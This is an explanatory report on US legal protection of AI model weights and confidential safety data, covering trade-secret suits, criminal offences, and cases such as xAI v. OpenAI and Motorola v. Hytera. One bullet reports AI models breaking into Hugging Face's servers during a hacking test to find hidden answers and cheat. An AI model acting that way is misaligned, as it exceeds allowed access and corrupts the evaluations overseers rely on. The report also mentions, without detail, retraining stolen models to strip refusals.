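# Legal protection of AI model weights and confidential safety data against theft

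## What can be stolen, who steals it, and what the law calls it

An AI model's weights are the numbers that make up the trained model. A frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable models of the day, spends hundreds of millions of dollars finding these numbers and stores them on servers where an employee, a competitor, a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service might copy them. Trade-secret law forbids this copying in the United States and many other countries. The owner may sue, prosecutors may bring charges, governments may cut a foreign beneficiary of the theft off from trade, and regulators may require the developer to guard its files better. Much the same law applies, though with more doubt, to confidential safety data, which is the unpublished material a developer holds on its model's dangers and safeguards.

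Lawsuits are slow and expensive, and a California court's judgment has little effect on a defendant who lives abroad and has no assets in the United States. Protection therefore depends a good deal on police, prosecutors and sanctions officials. How much they can do depends on what was stolen and, even more, on who stole it.

### Weights and safety data

To train a model, a developer feeds it text, images or code and adjusts its parameters, or weights, a little after each batch. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that a model has billions of these parameters, which together represent what it has learned. When a user asks a question, a computer turns the words into numbers and passes them through layers of arithmetic with the weights. The program that does this arithmetic is short and cheap compared with the weights, so anyone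 with the weights, a suitable program and enough chips has a working copy of the model. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier AI, treats access to the weights as functionally equivalent to having trained the model oneself, without the expense. A thief can also copy a model that has finished training but has not yet been released.

Some of a model's safeguards are outside the weights. The developer filters questions and answers, watches for misuse and closes accounts, but a stolen copy of the weights includes none of these protections. Other safeguards are in the weights themselves, because developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but a thief can disable these by retraining the model on harmful examples. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how people can do this to open-weight models,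 which anyone can download. Researchers are working on models that resist tampering, but nobody yet knows how well these would withstand a determined attacker. Closed models are on average more capable than open ones, so a thief who disables a closed model's safeguards could have a more dangerous model than any available for free.

The owner cannot recall or patch a stolen copy of the weights. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) warns that losing control of a powerful system's weights may badly weaken the government's ability to respond, and concludes that protections have to be in place before developers build such systems.

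Confidential safety data is a looser category, and examples help.

- Before release, testers may ask a model with its safeguards switched off to help design a pathogen. The developer publishes a summary of the result. The full record contains the model's actual answers, and perhaps notes on which of them an expert thought would work.
- Evaluators measure dangerous skills with problems whose solutions they keep secret, since a model that has seen the solutions gets a good score that means nothing. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own models, during a hacking test called ExploitGym, had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, and found secret information they could use to cheat.
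- A developer's safety team keeps a list of prompts that still get past the model's refusals. Someone who takes the list has no need of the weights, because the prompts work on the public service until the developer fixes the flaw.

### Who takes them

The usual ranking of attackers comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues published by RAND, an American policy research institute. The report ranks attackers in five classes by the skill and resources they can bring to an operation. Amateurs are in the lowest class, and professional hackers who go after easy targets are in the second. Crime syndicates and insiders share the third. The fourth class covers routine operations by leading state cyber agencies, and the fifth covers the top-priority operations of the most capable of those agencies. The report matches each class with a security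 level, so a developer at level three, for instance, should be able to stop a crime syndicate or a dishonest employee but probably not a state.

This is the right scale for a security engineer, but a prosecutor needs to know whether the taker had permission to be in the system, who benefits, and in which country the taker can be found. RAND groups the insider with the crime syndicate, though the two have little in common on those questions.

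A departing employee already has access through the job, so the offence is copying what the employee has no right to keep. Villasenor (2025), in *Trade Secrets and the Global AI Arms Race*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, gives the example of an engineer who has spent five years developing algorithms. She may not take the algorithms with her when she leaves, but she may use her general knowledge and experience to write new ones for someone else. An employee who steals is easier to identify than any other thief and, unless already out of the country, easier to arrest, because the employer usually knows where the employee lives and can search the logs for what was copied.

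A rival firm can steal by hiring an employee for what she brings with her. It can also get much of a model's ability without taking the weights file, by training its own model on the outputs, which is called distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributes much of China's apparent progress in AI to distillation. Unlike a lone employee, a rival has customers, revenue and often assets in the owner's country, so it has something to lose in court.

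Criminal groups want money. They can sell what they steal or demand a ransom for it, and they will often take whatever they find, including weights. A state-backed actor is a person, company or hacking group that a government directs, pays or shelters. The shelter matters most for the law, because investigators may know who committed the theft and still be unable to put anyone on trial. These categories overlap, since an employee may be working for a foreign ministry and a commercial rival may have a government behind it.

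Bengio and colleagues found that some developers commit to protecting their weights against crime syndicates and insiders, RAND's middle class of attackers, while others have made no public security commitment. The research they cite suggests that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. A coordinated effort could bring some improvements quickly, but securing buildings and the hardware supply chain would probably take years.

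These are mostly judgments about what companies promise. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) suggests that outsiders have no agreed way to check those promises. Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and research what AI security most needs. A national strategy to deter foreign states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets came first in importance, and protocols for auditing the security of AI companies came seventh, on a list of things still to be developed. The paper discloses that several of its authors work for Irregular, a firm that sells such audits, which is a reason to discount their enthusiasm for auditing somewhat. Self-interest is a less likely explanation for their finding that the protocols are still missing.

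### Confirmed thefts so far

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Intruders had broken into other systems at AI companies, such as Microsoft's email.

In the autumn of 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to access their model weights, and for an account of their defences. Alper's Reuters report on the letters, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, says that few cases of stolen weights are known and names none. Khanna's request suggests that Congress has no count of its own.

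The closest thing to a confirmed case came that same autumn at Fireworks AI, an American company that is not a frontier developer but runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports two intrusions. Fireworks discovered the first on 6 October, and investigators traced it to a well-known, financially motivated criminal group, which stole billing details and access credentials. On 24 October, intruders entered through an outside cloud provider, reached Fireworks' development machines and obtained datasets and "other AI-related data". According to Inc. Russia, Fireworks' own statement of 9 November listed model weights among the exposed material. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), which relays Bloomberg, describes "partially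 created" models and links them to the earlier breach.

The three accounts do not quite agree, and the last two are second-hand. Fireworks' business is giving developers access to open models, so the most likely loss is customers' adapted versions of weights that anyone can download. None of the accounts mentions a frontier developer's closed model. As of mid-November 2026, no theft of frontier weights had been publicly confirmed. This is limited reassurance, because copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice, and an owner who does notice has commercial reasons to keep quiet.

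### Weights as a trade secret

Section 1839(3) of title 18 of the US Code defines a trade secret for both federal criminal cases and private suits. The definition applies to financial, scientific, technical or engineering information of any type, including formulas, programs and codes, however it is stored. Model weights easily fit this description. To be a trade secret, the information must also have independent economic value, "actual or potential", because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means, and the owner must have taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret.

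One part of the definition is secrecy. Subscribers to a closed model see its answers but never its weights. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) showed that outsiders could use such answers to recover one layer of some commercial models, though the rest stayed hidden. American law generally counts reverse engineering as a proper means of learning a secret, so the weights remain legally secret from paying customers mainly because they are so hard to work out. If someone found an inexpensive way to reconstruct a whole model from its answers, this part of the definition would become much harder to satisfy.

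The developer owns the weights but cannot say what most of them do, whereas trade-secret law developed on the assumption that the owner knows the secret. Villasenor thinks the law can still apply, because the statute requires that other people not know the secret and sets no requirement for what the owner knows. He imagines an AI system that has developed an algorithm none of its makers understands. A rogue employee has the system print out a description, leaves without reading it, studies it later and builds a competing product. Villasenor argues that it would be absurd if the company had no claim. He does see a difficulty in bringing that claim, because a plaintiff has to describe the secret in some detail and cannot just point to a machine that works. This should be less of a problem for weights, at least while the copy is exact, because the owner can produce the file and show that the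 defendant's file matches it number for number. If the thief trains the copy further, many of the numbers will change, and proof will depend on experts.

A careless developer could lose its case on the requirement of "reasonable measures". The statute does not require perfect measures, and a theft does not prove that the measures were unreasonable. *Certified Safe* summarises RAND's work as indicating that even large investments in security may fail against the most capable states. A developer that kept out everyone else could fairly argue that its measures were reasonable. A company that let any engineer download the weights to a laptop would have a much weaker case. The security of other companies' computers matters too, since the intruders in the second Fireworks breach entered through a supplier. An owner that stores its weights with a cloud host will want a contract that binds the host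 to secrecy and some assurance that the host can comply.

The economic value of model weights seems easy to show, at least while nobody else has an equivalent model. The developer sells access to the model, and a competitor with a copy could sell the same thing without having paid for the training. Potential value also counts, which covers models not yet released. But the value can fade quickly. Bengio and colleagues put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open ones on prominent tests. Once a free model does the same work, keeping the old weights secret is worth far less, and this can easily happen before a lawsuit or prosecution ends. Safety data poses a different problem because a list of a model's weaknesses may have no obvious market value.

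Weights that the developer has published, such as those of DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama models, are not trade secrets, because anyone can have them. Companies that call a model open usually hold back the training data, the source code or the methods, and Villasenor points out that these can still be trade secrets. A thief who publishes stolen information remains liable for taking it, but once copies have spread widely enough, the information is generally known, and the owner may have no trade secret left to assert against the strangers who downloaded it.

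Trade-secret law suits model weights better than copyright or patent law because it requires neither an author nor publication, and because it focuses on how the taker got the information. Copyright protects original expression by a human author, but an automated process produces the weights, so it is doubtful that they have one. Copyright does protect the surrounding source code, which costs less to replace. A patent can cover a new method of training or running a model, but the inventor must publish how the method works, and the patent forbids others to use that method regardless of who has the weights.

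### The routes open to a legal response

If weights count as a trade secret, their owner can bring a private suit. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 created a federal right to sue, and nearly all states have a similar law. The owner decides whether to sue, pays the lawyers and collects any damages.

The government decides whether to bring a criminal prosecution and pays for it. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 contains two offences. Section 1832, theft of trade secrets, covers taking for the economic benefit of anyone other than the owner and requires no link to a foreign state. Section 1831, economic espionage, applies when the taker intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government or a body tied to one. A prosecution under either section depends on the authorities being able to bring the defendant to court.

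The US government can impose sanctions without bringing a defendant to court. It can bar a foreign company from buying American goods or using American banks even if the company's managers stay in their own country. In April 2026, House Republicans proposed using the Commerce Department's blacklist and the president's emergency economic powers against Chinese and Russian firms that copy American models by distillation, as The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* reported.

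The remaining approach is for a legislature or a president to require developers to secure their weights, or to tell the authorities how they do it. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 would have required developers of certain large models to report the physical and digital measures protecting their weights, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. That May, Villasenor criticised the reporting requirement, telling the subcommittee that a government database describing every leading developer's defences would immediately have become a prime target for state-sponsored hackers.

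## Private trade-secret suits: what they cost and when owners do not bring them

Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, an owner can ask a federal court for damages and for orders against the use of a stolen secret. Companies filed a record 1,500 trade-secret cases in the federal courts in 2025. ABA Journal's *Record number of trade secret case filed in 2025, new report says*, which takes that count from the legal analytics firm Lex Machina, also reports that cases are settling less often and taking longer. No theft of frontier weights has been confirmed, so the evidence on how a suit over them would go comes from cases about source code, business documents and two-way radios.

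### Cost and duration

The best-known figures on cost come from the American Intellectual Property Law Association, which surveys lawyers every two years. Its *Report of the Economic Survey* (2025) gives these median costs for trade-secret suits in 2024. Each column includes the costs in the column before it.

| Amount in dispute | Opening the case | Through discovery and motions | Through trial and appeal |
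|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1 million | $24,000 | $112,500 | $275,000 |
| $1 million to $10 million | $50,000 | $300,000 | $925,000 |
| $10 million to $25 million | $100,000 | $400,000 | $1 million |
| $25 million or more | $120,000 | $2.5 million | $3 million |

These figures are rough, since only 12 lawyers supplied the matching averages and AIPLA advises caution with any question that drew 30 answers or fewer. The median for the largest cases fell from $7.5 million in 2018 to $2.75 million in 2022, probably more because of who answered than because of what lawyers charged. A hard-fought case can cost far more than the median. Motorola Solutions won $34.2 million for attorneys' fees alone in its suit against Hytera, a Chinese radio maker, according to Motorola Solutions' *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to investors.

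Time may matter more than money to a company that sells AI. Mondaq's *The DTSA Turns Ten*, which also uses Lex Machina's data, looks at federal cases from 2023 to 2025. The 157 cases that reached trial took a median of 1,124 days to get there, and rulings without trial took a median of 796. Bengio and colleagues found that closed models have only a short lead over free ones, so free models might well overtake a stolen model two years before the case reached a jury. About 65% of the cases probably settled. Owners won 15% and defendants 4%, and most of the rest ended on procedural grounds. The ratio of owners' wins to defendants' wins somewhat overstates owners' chances, since weak cases tend to drop out early and some wins are probably default judgments against people who never came to court.

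### Naming the secret and stopping the taker

The owner first has to tell the court what the secret is, which costs little compared with the later stages. California's trade-secret law requires a reasonably specific description before the owner can demand the other side's documents. In *Quintara Biosciences v. Ruifeng Biztech* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the federal Act contains no such rule, so an owner can begin with a looser description and refine it later. The final description must not be so broad that the defendant will find parts of it in published papers, or so narrow that the defendant can claim to have used something else. A file of weights is easy to identify, but a training method is harder, and so is a safety team's knowledge of which attacks work. The owner must also describe the safety team's knowledge under seal to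 avoid giving it away.

The owner can immediately ask for a temporary restraining order, which forbids the defendant to use or pass on the material early in the case. Elon Musk's company xAI asked for one in August 2025 when it sued its former engineer Xuechen Li. Its *Complaint* (2025) accused him of breaching his confidentiality agreement, among other claims. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), xAI alleged that Li had confessed in meetings and in a handwritten note, and had then handed over his devices. It also alleged that a few days earlier he had changed the password to an account holding downloaded secrets, so his permission to search was of little use.

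xAI filed on 28 August and had its order on 2 September. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) also permitted xAI to start gathering evidence early. Li's lawyer accepted that an order was coming but worried about his client's right not to incriminate himself in a possible criminal case, as Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports. This is a common difficulty when a civil suit and a criminal investigation overlap. The owner wants the defendant to say where the copies are, and the defendant has a good reason to say nothing.

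Still, the order kept Li from taking a job at OpenAI, and OpenAI withdrew its offer, according to *Musk has no proof OpenAI stole xAI trade secrets, judge rules*. The Act does not let a judge restrict someone's employment merely because of what he knows, but xAI had evidence of copying. Against a known insider who is still in the country, an emergency order may give the owner most of what it wants within days, though it cannot establish whether another copy exists.

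In extreme cases the Act lets a court send officers to seize property without warning the defendant. The owner must show that the defendant would evade an ordinary order, actually has the secret, and would hide or destroy it if warned. The owner must also post security, and owes damages if the seizure proves wrongful. This remedy suits a prototype, or a laptop holding the only copy. For weights, the owner would have to know every place the file had gone, and American officers could not seize servers abroad.

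Courts can grant emergency relief against companies too. Mealey's *Preliminary Injunction Granted In Trade Secrets Case Between 2 AI Data Platforms* (2026) reports that a California judge barred a firm that supplies labelled data to AI developers from using, disclosing or destroying information it had allegedly obtained by interviewing and hiring an employee of another such firm. A preliminary injunction lasts until trial.

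### Proving that a rival used the secret

xAI had much less success against OpenAI itself. It sued in September 2025, and Mondaq's *XAI V. OpenAI* (2026) sets out its theory. Eight xAI engineers and executives had allegedly left for OpenAI in quick succession that summer. Two of them, Li and Jimmy Fraiture, had allegedly copied source code and other confidential material around the time they accepted OpenAI's offers. xAI argued that OpenAI had organised the departures to get its secrets, or had at least benefited from them.

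Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI on 24 February 2026, saying that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI" (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code*, 2026). An owner suing a former employee's new employer has to allege facts suggesting that the employer itself acquired, disclosed or used the secret. Courts in some states will infer this when the employee moves to a very similar job, on the theory that he cannot help using what he knows. California courts reject the theory because it would turn every confidentiality agreement into a ban on working for a competitor.

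Lin gave xAI three weeks to improve its complaint. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that xAI asked for six months to investigate, but she refused, holding that it should have investigated before suing. On 15 June she dismissed the case again, without leave to amend. She reasoned that asking a recruit about his past work does not amount to encouraging him to steal, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026) adds that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take anything.

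The parties argued over a recruiter's text message that read "nw", which OpenAI explained as "no worries". Lin found that the message would not have been enough even if xAI had read it correctly. The success of xAI's order against Li also hurt its case, because Li never started at OpenAI and so could not have used xAI's secrets there. xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026).

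Both dismissals came before discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath, so xAI never got to look for its code in OpenAI's files. xAI may have had no case, and the rule protects firms and employees from rivals who sue on suspicion. But under the same rule, a developer that suspected a competitor of running its stolen weights would need evidence from outside the competitor's servers, such as a witness or a telling similarity between the two models' answers, before a court would allow discovery.

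If the case survives, discovery will probably be the most expensive part. AIPLA's median cost for the largest suits is $2.5 million by the end of discovery, and trial and appeal add only another $500,000. Much of the money goes on experts who examine the defendant's systems. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a law firm's article, explains that it is hard to prove that a stolen secret went into an AI model, because the finished model may contain no recognisable piece of it. The closest precedent it cites is *WeRide v. Kun Huang* (2019), in which a self-driving-car company accused former executives of copying its code for a competitor. The court granted WeRide a preliminary injunction, and a year later struck out several defendants' answers because they had destroyed evidence. This severe penalty helps only owners who can show that the destroyed evidence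 existed.

### Trial and damages

The owner only has to persuade the jury that its version is more likely true than not, but a win at trial may not be final. In July 2026 the Ninth Circuit threw out a $40 million verdict for Comet Technologies and ordered a new trial because the trial judge had wrongly made the defendant prove that others could have discovered or reverse-engineered the secrets lawfully (Law360, *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict*). Under this ruling, the owner must prove that they could not. The two largest jury awards of the first half of 2025, against Walmart and in favour of the software company TriZetto, both came from retrials, according to the consulting firm Charles River Associates (2025). Together they made up more than 60% of all damages in trade-secret cases in that period.

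The Act lets the owner recover its losses plus any of the taker's gains not already counted in those losses, or a reasonable royalty instead. If the taking was wilful and malicious, the court can add exemplary damages of up to twice that amount and award attorneys' fees. JD Supra's *January Trade Secrets Litigation Brief* reports that juries awarded more than $716 million in actual damages and $510 million in punitive damages between 2023 and 2025.

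A developer whose model weights are stolen might not be able to recover the training costs that the thief avoided, though these are the obvious measure of damages. In TriZetto's first trial against its rival Syntel, a jury awarded it about $285 million for the development costs that Syntel had saved. The federal appeals court in New York threw out that award in 2023, largely because TriZetto still had its secrets and their value had not suffered beyond its lost profits. A developer also still has its weights after a rival copies them, so if the rival has earned little from them so far, damages could be small compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars spent on training.

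After a verdict the owner can ask for a permanent injunction, but for a model that ages this fast the early orders matter more.

### Collecting from Hytera

Motorola's case is about the best that an owner can expect against a large foreign company. According to Courthouse News, Motorola claimed that Hytera had lured away several of its engineers, who then took more than 7,000 documents. Motorola sued in 2017. In 2020 a Chicago jury deliberated for little more than two hours and awarded everything Motorola had asked for: $345.76 million in compensation and $418.8 million in exemplary damages (Kirkland & Ellis, *Motorola Wins $764 Million in Radio Trade Secret Trial*, 2020). The trial court later cut this to $543.7 million and added interest, costs and fees, for a total of $631.6 million according to Wolf's *Motorola Solutions Recovers $232 Million From Hytera* (2026).

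The main question on appeal was whether an American company could sue over radios sold in other countries. In 2024 the Seventh Circuit, the appeals court for Illinois and its neighbours, held that it could if someone had committed an act furthering the theft in the United States. The court upheld $407.4 million in trade-secret damages and told the trial court to recalculate a smaller copyright award. Hytera (2025) asked the Supreme Court to intervene, arguing that the provision extending the law abroad mentions only "offenses", and so covers prosecutions but not private suits. The damages still stood in July 2026.

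Hytera was slow to pay. Its two American subsidiaries entered bankruptcy in 2020, and it opened a competing case in China. NTD's *Chinese Company Targeted Motorola Trade Secrets, Fined $50 Million* reports that the Chicago court held Hytera in contempt three times and fined it $1 million a day until it dropped the Chinese suit. In September 2025, Motorola Solutions complained in *Hytera Continues to Use Stolen Trade Secrets* that the secrets were still in Hytera's products. Hytera paid $157 million in 2025, of which $16 million went to withholding tax, according to Motorola Solutions' *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026).

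By 4 July 2026, nine years after Motorola sued, Hytera had paid $232 million towards the judgment, about 37% of the total. Wolf's figure of nearly half includes $61 million in royalties on later sales, which are not part of the original award. In the Chinese press, Jiemian's *Hytera ordered to pay $50 million in US trade secret case* gives a figure of $258 million paid by January 2026, perhaps because it treats royalties and taxes differently.

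Part of the pressure on Hytera to pay now comes from a prosecution. Hytera pleaded guilty in 2025 to conspiring to steal the secrets, and in March 2026 the court required it, as a condition of probation, to pay Motorola $100 million a year until it has cleared the civil judgment. Motorola would probably have to wait until about 2030 for the rest. Courts could also threaten Hytera's sales because it has customers around the world, whereas a hacking unit inside a foreign ministry has no sales to threaten.

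### When suing is worth the money

An owner who cares only about money should sue if the chance of winning, multiplied by the amount it could collect, exceeds the cost of the case. In a hypothetical example, an engineer has copied a developer's weights and could pay $5 million by selling a house and some shares. If the developer has a 0.6 chance of winning and the case would cost $4 million, the expected recovery is $3 million (0.6 × $5 million), so the developer would lose $1 million on average by suing. The result is the same whether the theft did $10 million or $10 billion of harm, because the engineer can pay only $5 million. An award of attorneys' fees would not help, since it would come out of the same $5 million.

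An injunction can make a suit worth bringing. Suppose that a competitor is about to launch a product built on the copied weights, which would cost the developer $10 million in sales, and that the developer has a 50% chance of getting an order that stops the launch. That chance is worth $5 million, which turns the suit's expected loss of $1 million into an expected gain of $4 million. This probably explains xAI's haste against Li better than any hope of damages. But an injunction is worth only the losses that compliance would prevent. If the weights are already on the internet, or in a country that ignores American judgments, it adds almost nothing, and the suit again has an expected loss of $1 million.

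A frontier developer can afford to lose $1 million and might sue anyway to warn its other employees. But suing also has drawbacks that no survey of legal fees includes. The defendant will dispute whether the owner took reasonable measures to protect the secret, and will demand its security records as evidence. Investors and customers will learn of the theft. A developer might reasonably decide to fix the vulnerability and keep the theft private.

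### Deterring the next thief

Suits can also deter theft. Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the founding work in the economics of law enforcement, assumes that an offender compares the gain from a crime with the chance of punishment multiplied by its severity. The deterrence condition is therefore that this product exceeds the gain. Becker saw that a government could spend less on police by catching fewer offenders and fining them more.

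The Act's cap on exemplary damages limits how much the threat of a suit can deter theft. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the taker gains $30 million and that compensation equals the gain. With the maximum exemplary damages, the taker pays $90 million, three times what it gained, so the threat deters theft only if the chance of having to pay is above one in three. If the owner has a 0.6 chance of noticing the theft, a 0.7 chance of then finding the taker and deciding to sue, and a 0.6 chance of then winning and collecting, the combined chance is about 0.25. The expected payment is about $22.5 million, which is less than the taker's gain. The one-in-three threshold follows from the Act whenever compensation equals the taker's gain, and it falls if the owner's losses are larger than that gain. A fast injunction also helps by taking away some of the gain.

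An engineer who steals trade secrets but has few assets is not worth suing for money, so the chance of a damages suit is close to zero, and a larger penalty on paper does not raise it.

William Landes and Richard Posner warned in *The Private Enforcement of Law* (1975) that if private enforcers keep the fines, high fines attract more of them and society ends up with too much enforcement. Trade-secret law can have a similar problem when a company sues to frighten employees out of leaving. OpenAI, for example, accused xAI of trying to "bully" former staff. Landes and Posner thought private enforcement worked best where the victim already knows who is responsible, as with a broken contract. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell make a similar point in *The Economic Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (2000), and add that fines cannot deter people who are unable to pay them, which is a reason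 for imprisonment. An employee who copies weights is often easy to identify but almost never able to pay for the harm, so on their account the case for public enforcement rests mainly on his inability to pay. With an unknown hacker, it also rests on the need for investigators who can compel people to hand over evidence.

### Harm to other people, and what owners do well

An owner deciding whether to sue also has little financial reason to count harm to strangers. Suppose that a stolen model, with its safeguards removed, has a 2% chance of helping someone do $1 billion of damage to people who have never dealt with the developer, and that a suit would recover enough copies to halve that chance. The suit would spare those people $10 million in expected damage. The developer would still expect to lose $1 million by suing, because the Act measures damages by the owner's losses and the taker's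 gains, and the developer cannot collect for anyone else. The developer might lose customers in a scandal and would count that loss, but only because it is its own. Other developers also benefit when a suit deters a thief, and they pay nothing towards it. Owners may therefore have no financial reason to pursue the thefts that most threaten the public.

Private suits still have advantages over criminal prosecution. The owner knows its own systems and can usually tell sooner than an investigator what is missing and who had access to it. It also controls the case, so it can sue without persuading a prosecutor to act, ask for a narrow order that protects its product, and settle once it has what it needs. It can win on evidence that would not prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. A private suit can also start sooner. Prosecutors indicted seven Hytera employees in 2021, four years after Motorola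 sued the company. An owner should not wait for the government if it has good logs and the rival it would sue is solvent and within the court's jurisdiction.

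## United States criminal offences and what prosecutors must prove

To convict someone of taking model weights, a US prosecutor must prove every element of a specific offence beyond reasonable doubt. Congress wrote the main offences without AI in mind, so the right charge depends on how the person got the file, whom they meant to help and where the theft took place. The table shows the maximum prison term each offence normally carries for someone with no prior conviction.

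| Offence | What the taker must intend or know | Longest term | Conduct abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of trade secrets (18 U.S.C. 1832) | Intends someone other than the owner to gain economically, and intends or knows that the owner will suffer injury | 10 years | Covered if the taker is American, or if an act furthering the offence happens in the United States |
| Economic espionage (18 U.S.C. 1831) | Intends or knows that a foreign government, or a body or person tied to one, will benefit | 15 years | Same as for theft of trade secrets |
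| Computer intrusion (18 U.S.C. 1030) | Intentionally enters a computer, or part of one, without permission | 5 years for taking valuable information | Covers foreign computers whose use affects American commerce or communications |
| Interception of conversations (18 U.S.C. 2511) | Intentionally uses, or tries to use, a recording device | 5 years | Courts generally confine it to interceptions inside the United States |

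### Theft of trade secrets and economic espionage

Both offences cover stealing a trade secret, copying or sending it without permission, and receiving it while knowing that someone took it without permission. Attempts and conspiracies carry the same maximum penalties as the completed crime.

For theft of trade secrets, the prosecution must prove that:

- the information was a trade secret;
- it related to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce, or one that the owner meant to use there;
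- the defendant knowingly took, copied, sent or received it without permission;
- the defendant intended someone other than the owner to benefit economically;
- the defendant intended to injure the owner, or knew that the theft would do so.

In 2012 the federal appeals court in New York overturned the conviction of Sergey Aleynikov, a Goldman Sachs programmer who had copied source code from the bank's high-speed trading system on his way to a new job. The court held that the system lacked the link to commerce that section 1832 required, because the bank had built it for its own use and had no plan to sell it. Congress amended the section later that year to cover products and services that a business merely uses in commerce. Under the old wording, someone who stole a model that its developer kept for internal research might have had the same defence.

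Courts have generally read "knowingly" to mean that the defendant knew that the information belonged to someone else and that he had no right to take it. He does not have to have known the legal definition of a trade secret.

To prove economic espionage, prosecutors must show that the defendant intended or knew that the offence would benefit a foreign government, a "foreign instrumentality" or a foreign agent. They need not prove a connection to commerce or injury to the owner. The benefit can be military or diplomatic, and the government need not have received it. A company counts as an instrumentality only if a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors or dominates it, so working for a foreign company is not enough. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, a grand jury first charged the Google engineer Linwei Ding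 with four counts of trade secret theft, although it accused him of secretly working for two companies in China. Prosecutors added economic espionage charges about a year later.

A company that commits either offence can be fined up to three times the secret's value to it, or up to a fixed sum if that is higher ($5 million for theft, $10 million for economic espionage). The value includes the research costs the company avoided. If a rival knowingly received stolen weights that would have cost it $300 million to develop, and a jury accepted that figure, the fine could reach $900 million. TriZetto could not keep damages for avoided costs in its civil case against Syntel, so the criminal law is harsher on this point. The developer would not receive the fine, but the court would have to order the rival to pay restitution for the developer's own losses.

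Section 1837 determines when both offences apply to conduct abroad, and Motorola relied on it to claim damages for radios that Hytera sold in other countries. The section applies if the taker is a US citizen, permanent resident or American organisation, or if someone commits an act furthering the offence in the United States. A foreign hacker who makes a server in Oregon send him the weights has probably committed such an act. But if he takes a copy that the developer keeps in a Norwegian data centre, without accessing anything in the United States, section 1837 may not apply, even though the owner is American.

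### Computer intrusion

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 would probably cover the Norwegian theft, since its definition of a protected computer includes foreign machines whose use affects American commerce. It forbids obtaining information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. The information does not have to be secret or valuable. The offence is a misdemeanour with a maximum sentence of one year, but the maximum rises to five years if the taker acts for financial gain, if the intrusion furthers another crime, or if the information is worth more than $5,000, as any frontier model's weights are.

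The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is much less useful against insiders. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a Georgia police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use for work. The government argued that he had exceeded his authorised access by using it for an improper purpose. The Supreme Court disagreed, six to three, holding that people exceed authorised access only when they get information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files, folders or databases. The majority worried that the government's reading would criminalise employees who send a personal email from a work computer against company rules. Justice Thomas, dissenting, compared the sergeant to a valet who may park a customer's car but may not take it for a joyride.

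Under *Van Buren*, an engineer whose job lets her open the weights folder does not commit this offence by copying it to her own drive, whatever her motives, though she probably would if she opened it with a colleague's password. Limiting access to a few people therefore improves a developer's legal protection as well as its security, because any other employee who gets in commits a crime by doing so. The Court left open whether a written policy can put files off limits without a technical barrier. Since 2022, the Justice Department's charging policy has required a barrier in the computer's code or configuration, so breaking a rule in the staff handbook is unlikely to lead to this charge.

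### Interception of conversations

A person can also learn a developer's secrets by eavesdropping. In October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer and Saudi national. AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* reports that the company found a recorder in a USB port behind a conference-room television, then installed a camera that filmed Alfozan checking behind the television. The Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man* (2026) reports that his lawyer denies any foreign plot. No court has yet tested the allegations.

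Prosecutors charged Alfozan under the federal Wiretap Act, which forbids intentionally using a device to intercept a spoken conversation when the speakers reasonably expect that nobody is listening in. The Act also makes it a crime to "endeavour" to do this, so prosecutors need not prove that the recorder captured anything. This could matter because Gioino (2026), in *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*, reports that OpenAI could not recover or decrypt any file on the memory card. Prosecutors also need not prove who was meant to benefit, whereas a charge of attempted economic espionage would require proof of an intended foreign beneficiary. AP found nothing in the complaint about why Alfozan wanted the recordings, and National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* adds that the authorities have not publicly established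 a role for any foreign government.

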